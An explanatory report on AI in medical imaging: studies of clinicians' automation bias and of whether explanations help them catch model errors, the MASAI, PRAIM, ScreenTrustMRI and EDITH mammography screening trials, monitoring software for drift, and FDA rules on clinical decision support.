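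Reliance hardly changed either. The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of estimates showing appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither difference was significant. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying its estimates. They were less comfortable with the idea of using such software at work after the experiment than before it.

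The test was small, and none of the sonographers was an expert at the task, because they normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the gain.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Accuracy was 82.5% without the model, 87.7% with its answer and 88.5% with a heatmap added to explain it, so the answer accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained. The explanation did change some decisions, but 31% of those changes were wrong, so many of its effects cancelled out.

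Explanations may help less expert doctors more. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped doctors who weren't radiologists to read X-rays but made no significant difference to radiologists. All the advice in that study was right, however. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a study on choosing antidepressants, which found that explanations for wrong predictions made clinicians' choices worse.

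### Automation bias in mammography

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, which runs from clearly normal to almost certainly cancer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with grades that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten grades were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

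| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared accuracy with wrong suggestions to accuracy with right ones, not to accuracy without any suggestions, so part of the drop comes from losing correct help. Hospitals also wouldn't knowingly use a product that starts out perfect and then immediately gets 30% of grades wrong. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but it doesn't show how often this leads to mistakes in screening.

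*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without software. Where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings normal without it and only 7 of 30 with it. The three very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 normal both times. They may have been better at recognising harmless variations in the arteries, but three readers are too few to show that experience always protects against false alarms.

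Ud Din and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' over-reliance on the software's wrong suggestions. In another breast cancer study, by Rezaeian and colleagues (2025), 28 clinicians made less accurate diagnoses as the software gave them more detailed explanations.

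### Explanations in words

Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether a language model's written explanations help people decide. The participants weren't clinicians and the tasks weren't medical, so the results are only a guide to what might happen in a hospital.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only a language model's prediction, and others also saw its reasons, written in neutral or persuasive language. Seeing the reasons made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy.

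Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the task makes a large difference. They gave 27 people visual puzzles with one picture missing from a pattern. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when participants saw the model's answer, then stayed at about that level when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

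The researchers then gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school entrance test, with a model that was right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 48.5% with the model's answer alone and 72.5% with its written explanation. People also corrected 47.5% of the model's mistakes with the explanation and 27.5% without it. This is one of the few results in which an explanation clearly helped people catch errors.

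This is probably because a logical argument puts everything needed to check it on the page, so a reader can find the step that doesn't follow. An explanation of a visual puzzle, and perhaps of a scan, describes patterns that the reader may not be able to see. If so, written reasons should help more with a drug recommendation, where a doctor can check them against the patient's notes and the published evidence, than with a faint shadow on an X-ray. Nobody has yet compared the two directly.

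### Which kinds of explanation did better

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Of these, 37 tested heatmaps or similar displays. Clinicians often rated these displays as clear and said they increased their trust, but the better experiments found little or no gain in accuracy.

Explanations based on examples, such as similar past cases and counterfactual images, did better. In one study with 16 readers, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Explanations based on medical concepts also looked promising. Radiologists reading prostate MRI scans did well in one study with explanations that used signs they already knew, while those in another study rated heatmaps poorly.

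The evidence for this ranking is thin. The prostate studies had ten and seven radiologists and used different designs. The strongest study of counterfactual images had 118 participants, but they weren't medical experts, and the results that favored counterfactuals were for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The Johns Hopkins experiment came closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches with doctors, and in it boxes worked better than example X-rays. Showing one typical X-ray is a weak form of explanation by example, so the results don't flatly contradict each other, but they are too mixed to show which approach is better.

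Most of the studies are also small and weak. About two-thirds had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight at low risk of bias. The review reports that 23 of 34 studies found better decisions with explanations, but that count includes the neurosurgeon study, in which nearly all the improvement came from the model's answer rather than its explanation. Some of the other positive results may have the same flaw.

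Only six of the 51 studies set out to measure whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found that they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong outputs, and the others found no effect or a mixed one. In both studies where explanations helped, the researchers had designed them to make clinicians think carefully before accepting an output.

Ud Din and colleagues also say that the field has no randomised controlled trials. That may be true of trials with real patients, but the experiment with 457 clinicians was randomised, and their review omits it. Including it would have strengthened the finding that ordinary image explanations offer little protection against a bad model.

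### Why explanations often fail to help

Researchers have suggested several reasons, and more than one may be right. Perhaps people take an explanation as a sign that the software is competent. This would explain why Marusich and colleagues' participants followed the model more often even when it was wrong. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) may show something similar among trainee radiologists. Those whose confidence changed but whose grade did not mostly said they had trusted the AI over their own first judgment.

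Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this idea with 240 people judging the prices of used cars. The software made one assessment of each car from its photographs and another from its specifications, then combined the two. People followed its advice more often when they could see that the two assessments agreed. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so people could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was right. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference to their decisions. A hospital program that reported agreement between a scan and a blood test could likewise persuade clinicians to follow its advice, even if agreement did not make that advice more likely to be right.

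Yet explanations don't always increase reliance. They had no significant effect on how much the sonographers relied on the model or said they trusted it, and if anything trust fell slightly. One sonographer said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

Lack of time may be another cause of over-reliance, because an explanation can't help a doctor who has no time to study it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found a few in which over-reliance was associated with time pressure or with very reassuring explanations. But the physicians in the experiments described here were not under time pressure, and they still accepted many wrong outputs. An eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), cited by Ud Din and colleagues, found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than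 when it was safe. More time might not have helped them, because they had no way of knowing which explanations needed a closer look.

An explanation may also fail because it doesn't match the way clinicians reason. Sonographers are used to measurements and landmarks, and none had used heatmaps to analyse images before. One said that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". The Moorfields optometrists had a similar difficulty when they mistook harmless traces on the tissue map for disease. Explanations that used medical concepts or written logic had better results, which fits this account because people could compare them with their own reasoning. This is probably the most useful of these ideas, because developers can change the form of an explanation more easily than a doctor's workload.

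The effect of explanations also varied widely between sonographers. Two of them cut their average error by about seven days, while the average error of two others rose by more than four days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether factors such as age, experience or attitude to AI predicted these differences, and found none that did. With ten participants, they could have detected only a very strong pattern, and some of the differences must be due to chance.

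The sonographers could apparently say which explanations helped them. But work on prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues, which Nicolson and colleagues also cite, found no connection between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how much it influenced them. A hospital that chooses an explanation by asking its staff may therefore get one they like that makes no difference, or one that misleads them.

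### Attempts to improve reliance

The simplest remedy is to make clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's. Mishra and colleagues report that such "cognitive forcing" measures reduce over-reliance but take more effort. These measures are unlikely to be enough alone. The sonographers and the people solving visual puzzles had all given their own answers first, and explanations still didn't significantly improve their accuracy. In a busy clinic, staff might also start entering a token answer just to see the software's.

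The two designs that reduced over-reliance in Ud Din and colleagues' review both came from Cabitza and colleagues. In one, which Cabitza and colleagues compare to a court case, clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single answer with its reasons. In the other, clinicians saw similar past cases that they had to compare with the patient's. Both designs make it harder to accept an answer passively. But the studies had only 10 and 16 participants, and neither followed them long enough to show whether they would keep making the effort.

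Giving people the model's probability for each possible answer has had mixed results. With the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the model's mistakes and people who read an explanation corrected 16.2%, though the differences between the types of help were not statistically significant. With the logic questions, probabilities were no better than the answer alone. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that software should show information about conflicts only when its sources disagree, along with what the disagreement means for the software's reliability.

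Another approach is to use a fixed rule, rather than each person's judgment, to decide when to rely on the model. Cohen and colleagues used answers they had already collected on the visual puzzles to calculate the effect of accepting the model's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. They did not test the rule with new people. In medicine, it would also depend on the model having low confidence when it is wrong, and a network that has learned a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence.

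## Relying on tested performance instead of explanations

If explanations rarely help clinicians spot a model's mistakes, a hospital could instead judge the model only by how often it is right and whether patients do better when clinicians use it. Several philosophers and medical researchers have defended this view. The best support comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found more cancers while doing 44% less mammogram reading. But the trial tested one product on one type of mammography machine, so hospitals elsewhere have to check whether the results apply to their own patients.

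### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London set out the argument in 2019. In outline, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Doctors are right to use a treatment whose mechanism nobody understands if good trials show that it works.
2. Good tests can show in the same way that a model works.
3. A plausible explanation can't replace such tests, because plausible explanations in medicine often turn out to be false.
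4. So doctors may use a well-tested model that nobody can explain, and shouldn't prefer a less accurate one just because they can follow it.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on convincing theories, on the other hand, have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave vitamin A and a related substance to people at high risk of lung cancer, and more of them developed the disease and more of them died than in the comparison group.

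London also points out that experienced doctors often can't say how they weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and test results. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 for a different reason. They argued that current methods can't reliably explain a model's output for an individual patient, so hospitals should focus on validating models thoroughly. In 2022 McCoy and colleagues argued that evidence-based medicine has never required explanations and that machine learning doesn't need them either.

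The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is more doubtful, because a model's accuracy can change from one scanner to another, while an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies reliabilism to the question of when a doctor is justified in believing an output she can't explain. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing how the retina works. For software, signs of reliability include validation tests, stable results when conditions change slightly, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts.

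Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what the doctor should do. She might be justified in believing that a lump is probably cancer and still have to decide with the patient whether to operate. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between justified belief and justified action. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge in their reply, *Response to our reviewers*, that many critics questioned whether reliability can be an alternative to transparency. Whether it can depends partly on how good the tests are, because a network that recognises which hospital took an X-ray can pass a validation test on new patients from the same hospitals.

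### How the Swedish trial used the software

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, which two radiologists normally read. The MASAI trial, led from Lund University, randomly assigned women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

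The software, Transpara, gave each woman's mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

Most of the saving in work came from the sorting. If a share f of the women have two readings and the rest have one, the number of readings falls by:

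saving = (2 − (1 + f)) / 2 = (1 − f) / 2

Ignoring any extra readings to settle disagreements, the trial's saving of 44.2% implies that f, the share of women with two readers, was about 12%. About seven women in eight therefore had one reader instead of two.

The software tested in MASAI gave radiologists a simple local explanation by marking the spots it flagged as suspicious, so they could look there and disagree. The marks didn't explain why the software rated another woman's images safe enough for a single reader, and radiologists relied on the score for that. Because the trial tested the scores and marks together, we can't tell from it whether the software would have done as well without the marks.

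### Why the trial did not prove a 12% reduction

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. These cancers are often aggressive. Readers missed some of them on the mammogram, while others grew later.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, gives the detection rates:

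| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 12% lower than the standard rate (a ratio of 0.88). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* correctly reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" among the women in the trial. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) credits AI-assisted screening with the reduction, but the trial doesn't establish that AI-assisted screening caused it.

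There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11. Even if both kinds of screening were equally good, the two numbers would rarely be identical. The typical size of a chance difference between two such counts is about the square root of their sum:

√(82 + 93) ≈ 13

The actual difference was smaller than that. Gommers and colleagues report a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Their 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

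The trial was designed to answer an easier question, whether AI-supported screening is non-inferior, meaning not worse than standard screening by more than a margin set in advance, in this case 20%. The software narrowly passed, since the worst plausible result was an 18% increase in interval cancers. The ASCO Post's figures work out to 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI, with a plausible range from 70 fewer to 28 more.

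Non-inferiority is still a valuable result. A hospital short of radiologists would gain a lot from halving the reading work for most scans, provided that screening got no worse.

Lund University also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 versus 59). By the same rough calculation, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 10. The observed difference of 16 is suggestive, but the paper presents these comparisons only as descriptions.

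The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Sensitivity in screening is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so it can rise when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers hardly fall. That is mostly what happened, as the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

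Some of those extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening, so finding them sooner may have helped. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding those would be overdiagnosis. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never does. Longer follow-up will show more about how much overdiagnosis there was.

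False alarms did not increase much, if at all. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

### The German study and the trouble with letting radiologists choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of a different product, Vara, at 12 German screening sites. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes Vara.

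The software tagged more than half of the mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It scored about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and for these it had a "safety net". In this form of cognitive forcing, the radiologist read the images first, and if she called them normal, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. She could then change her mind or reject the alert.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The team doesn't yet know how many of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.

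Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back similar numbers of women, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI.

PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. This left more of the difficult cases in the comparison group.

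The researchers corrected for this with overlap weighting, which gives most weight to mammograms that could easily have gone either way. Suppose a pair of radiologists uses AI for 90 of every 100 mammograms tagged normal. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9:

90 × 0.1 = 9

10 × 0.9 = 9

Both groups now count equally for this pair and this kind of mammogram. The correction made a large difference. Before it, radiologists called back more women when they used AI (44.5 per 1,000) than when they didn't (38.4). Eisemann and colleagues tested their method in several ways and got similar answers, so the results are probably sound. But the results depend on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's don't.

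PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if radiologists relied on the software completely. They found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms in the AI group that the software had tagged normal. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read any of the tagged mammograms, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a similar calculation for 30,724 past examinations in Norway, in which sorting by AI could have cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Both calculations use past images. A trial in which nobody looks at most of the mammograms would test London's argument much more directly, but neither MASAI nor PRAIM did this.

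### Choosing who gets an MRI scan

ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial reported in December 2026, used AI after radiologists had finished reading mammograms. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, explains that the software scored the mammograms of 59,810 women whose results had been normal and picked out 4,555, or 7.6%, as likely to have a cancer that mammography had missed. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial. The software is partly meant to limit the use of MRI scans, which find more tumours than mammograms but cost too much to offer everyone. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the software combines three models, which estimate a woman's underlying risk, how well her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and whether there are suspicious signs.

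The researchers offered some of the women an MRI scan, while the others had ordinary screening. Over 27 months, they counted late detections, meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast* (Hall, 2026) gives the rates as 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly 3 women with MRI and 17 without. The effect is large, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few cases.

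Here a doctor hardly needs an explanation for a woman's high score, because the MRI scan will show whether she has a tumour, independently of the software. If the score was wrong, she has had an unnecessary scan and some worry.

The trial shows that MRI helps women whom this software selects. It doesn't directly show that the software selects better than another method would, although the rate of late detection among women it scored as low risk was just under 3 per 1,000. The low-risk group was also far larger, so if these rates applied to everyone the software scored, about 119 late detections would occur in the high-risk group without MRI and about 160 in the low-risk group. Most late detections would therefore still happen even with a very good score. Gudmundsson reports that the software has no regulatory approval and that researchers still need to study its cost-effectiveness and whether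 it prevents deaths.

### The British trial

The UK's EDITH trial should answer several questions that MASAI left open. It is due to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres between May 2026 and November 2028, according to its entry in a public trial register, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (ISRCTN, 2025). The UK government rounded the number up to nearly 700,000 in its announcement, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*.

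Each centre will use one approved product and run three kinds of screening on different clinic days, with both the product and the days allocated at random. In the first, two experts read the images as usual. In the second, one expert reads them and the software acts as the second reader. In the third, the software reads first and sends low-scoring images to one expert and high-scoring ones to two, who can see its result. If readers disagree about whether to call a woman back, other experts decide. In the third kind, the highest-scoring images go to those experts automatically.

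The researchers will treat one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and up to two extra women called back per 1,000 as acceptable. The first results will come before anyone has counted the interval cancers, which takes at least three years in Britain, where screenings are further apart than in Sweden.

If the software can't read a woman's images, for example because she has breast implants, the usual two readers will read them, and EDITH will still count her in the group she was assigned to. This is the right way to count, because a hospital that buys the software will have such patients too. The Moorfields model would have looked more useful than it was if HERMES had left out the people whose scans the model couldn't process.

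### An average and the patient in the room

Critics of relying on trial results instead of explanations say that a trial gives only an average. A radiologist can learn from the MASAI trial that screening with AI finds about 80% of cancers, but not whether the software missed one in the images she is reading.

Drug trials have the same limitation. A trial may show that a drug helps 60 out of 100 patients without showing which 60, and doctors still prescribe it. Researchers can give more specific averages by reporting results for smaller groups. Gommers and colleagues did this and found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. An explanation of an individual output would be even more useful if it helped clinicians tell whether that output was right, but in most experiments explanations haven't done this.

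The objection is stronger when the clinician has information that the software lacks. A woman who has found a lump needs further tests even if her mammogram scored 1 out of 10. Her doctor doesn't need an explanation of the score to recognize this, but does need to know that the score is based only on the images.

Looking inside a model can also reveal a danger before any patient is exposed to it. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other people. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the scores to decide who could go home would have sent home people who badly needed care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct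 how it handled asthma.

A defender of London's view can reply that nobody had tested the network for deciding whom to admit, and that a trial of that use would have exposed the problem. This is true, but patients in the trial would have been harmed in the process. The example is a good reason for developers to examine their models, or to build ones that people can follow, before a trial begins, but a weaker reason to show explanations to busy clinicians after a trial has gone well.

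Some philosophers have replied to London that always preferring the more accurate black box could itself be a "lethal prejudice," to use his phrase, because doctors might make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model that they understood. Researchers can test this by giving each model to a different group of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes. The patient's outcome depends on how well the doctor and the model perform together, which is also what MASAI measured.

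### When the scanner or the software changes

A trial's results may not apply to later versions of the software or to another hospital's machines. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the MASAI trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that most of its radiologists were experienced. An inexperienced radiologist working alone might miss more of the cancers in scans that the software scored below 10.

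MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. When researchers compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rule, only one reader would examine the mammograms for 6.5% of these cancers, down from 12.9%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial didn't test it, and it took a separate comparison to show this. Vara had ten updates during PRAIM, three of which changed the AI models.

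The proper response is to repeat the tests, even if the model provides explanations, because a heatmap can look just as sensible after an update that has made the model worse. EDITH will compare the products on images from each make of mammography machine, which should show hospitals which products work with which machines.

### Most products have nothing like MASAI

Even in mammography, where researchers have tested AI more thoroughly than almost anywhere else in medicine, good trials are rare. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found eight studies that compared cancer detection with and without AI. Only three were randomised or paired prospective trials, and each tested a different use of AI. In MASAI, AI sorted the mammograms. In a second Swedish trial, it replaced one of two radiologists, and in a Korean study, it assisted radiologists who read alone. The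 review pools the three results but advises against using the pooled figure. A hospital that wants to replace a reader with AI therefore can't rely on MASAI alone.

Weaker tests can overstate AI's performance. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI ranked mammograms better than radiologists did in special reading experiments. When researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of ordinary screening patients, it performed about as well as the radiologists.

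This objection is correct about the evidence, so London's argument covers few products so far. But explanations can't substitute for testing, since a product with a heatmap and no trial is still untested. For untested products, hospitals can limit use to tasks where a clinician can check the output herself, as with organ outlines, or where another test will follow, as with MRI. An untested program that recommends drugs has neither safeguard.

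### Grounds for contesting a decision

A patient may want to challenge a decision, and her doctor may have to defend it. "The software is right 90% of the time" sounds like a poor answer to someone who thinks it was wrong about her. Véliz and colleagues mention accountability as one of the common fears about black boxes.

In screening, though, people can contest a result without knowing how the model produced it. A radiologist can reject an alert because she sees that the software has marked a harmless cyst. A woman can ask for a second reader or another scan. If she suspects that the software works badly for women like her, she needs its error rates for her age, ethnic group and breast density, which a heatmap of her own mammogram wouldn't show. EDITH plans to report results separately for these groups.

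She can't contest a result in these ways if she doesn't know that the hospital used software. Lund University says that women in AI-supported screening notice no difference, because the software is used only after the examination. A woman with a normal result might never learn that one radiologist read her images instead of two. Telling women takes little effort. Eisemann and colleagues report that the German sites informed women about the AI, and in EDITH, women will learn about it from their invitation letters and can opt out.

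Test results are a much poorer substitute for an explanation when the decision depends on what the patient values. McDougall argued, in discussing Watson, that a patient needs to know which goals take priority in a ranking of treatments. This is a kind of explanation, but her doctor could give it without knowing anything about the network's weights.

### What a hospital has to do

Relying on tested performance takes more work than buying the software. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls buying it "a rather low bar to get started", because a hospital in principle only has to connect the program to its existing systems. Many Swedish regions have begun.

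The hospital should first look for external validation of the software version it plans to use, with the same make of scanner, similar patients and the same division of work between software and staff. Its own test should then examine anything that doesn't match.

In a local test, the software runs on the hospital's images while staff carry on without seeing its output. They then compare its results with the diagnoses. A screening centre that sees 20,000 women a year might find about 120 cancers. If the software detects 80% of them, the margin of error is:

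1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 120) ≈ 0.07

The true sensitivity could be between about 73% and 87%. With only 20 cancers, the range would be about 62% to 98%. So a local test can't confirm that the software performs as well as it did in a trial, but it can detect a very large drop in performance. The Moorfields team needed only 116 patients to find that its model did badly on a new scanner.

The centre can also use the test to choose its cut-offs. Vara's developers set theirs on past German mammograms so that the software would tag about 60% as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In PRAIM, the actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%.

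After that, the hospital has to watch for drift, a change in the model's performance as patients, machines or software change. Counting mistakes directly is slow. At MASAI's rate, a centre screening 20,000 women a year would have about 31 interval cancers, and would wait two years to count them all. If the rate rose by a quarter, the number would be about 39, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A single centre could miss a serious decline for years, so screening programmes need to pool their figures.

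Tracking the software's outputs gives a faster warning. If it normally tags 60% of mammograms as normal, a centre with 1,700 mammograms a month should see a rate of about 58% to 62% in most months. A drop to 50% just after the centre replaces a scanner would be a clear reason to investigate. This check takes little effort, but it can't detect a model that tags the usual number of mammograms and gets more of them wrong. Hospitals should also keep a set of past cases with known diagnoses and rerun the software on it after every update. PRAIM's ten updates came about two months apart on average, so the rerun has to be quick.

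It's unclear how many hospitals do any of this. In PRAIM, the company that made the software monitored its predictions live, which is useful but means the company was evaluating its own product. Some hospitals have also monitored how people use the software, as in Mason and colleagues' audit of organ outlines and Doolan's check on how much staff were correcting. One of EDITH's aims is to develop a method for monitoring AI across the national screening programme, which suggests the programme didn't have a satisfactory one when the trial began.

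Finally, someone needs the authority to switch the software off, and a rule agreed in advance for when to do it. Otherwise staff will be tempted to explain away a bad month. The rule might be to stop using the software if the share of cases it tags as normal leaves its usual range for two weeks without a known cause, or if an update fails on the stored cases.

The hospital must also be able to manage without the software. Standard double reading for 20,000 women a year takes 40,000 readings, and the reduction seen in MASAI would bring that down to about 22,300. A centre that switched the software off would need about 340 more readings every week. If it had responded to the lower workload by employing fewer radiologists, it might keep using software it no longer trusted because it had nobody to do the extra readings.

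## What regulators require to be shown

Regulators mostly require developers to disclose facts about a tool, such as its purpose and how well it did in tests. They rarely require explanations of individual outputs. The main exception is an American rule that exempts some software from regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. Software that reads scans doesn't qualify, and developers of exempt software don't have to prove to the regulator that its advice is right.

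### The American exemption

The FDA regulates software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device. In December 2016 Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
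2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The condition about images is in the statute, so a developer can't avoid it by adding a better explanation. A program may be exempt if it takes the words "BI-RADS category 4" from a radiologist's report, but not if it analyses the mammogram. The guidance says only that the FDA has regulated products that analyse medical images for many years. There is a practical case for the distinction, though, because a doctor can compare a list of drugs with a guideline but can't recalculate a score from millions of brightness values.

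For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients it is for, what information it needs, and how the developer built and tested it. Much of this would fit on a "model facts" label like Duke's. But the guidance also recommends showing, for each patient, any missing or unexpected data and, ideally, how the software applied its logic to that patient's case. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review this information.

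The FDA's previous guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 28 September 2022. Critics argued that it imposed conditions the statute didn't contain, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes this as unusual for changes of this size. The FDA issued the current version, with a minor correction, on 29 January. None of these versions is binding.

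Since the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single answer, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart disease from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA would still regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Radiology gained little from the revision. The American College of Radiology (ACR) notes that any function that analyses medical images to generate diagnostic recommendations remains under FDA oversight.

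### A retinal classifier and a cancer adviser

The Moorfields model analyses an OCT scan, so it would fail the first condition of the American test no matter how carefully an optometrist checked its tissue map. Organ-outlining software also fails this condition because the FDA counts identifying normal structures in an image as analysis.

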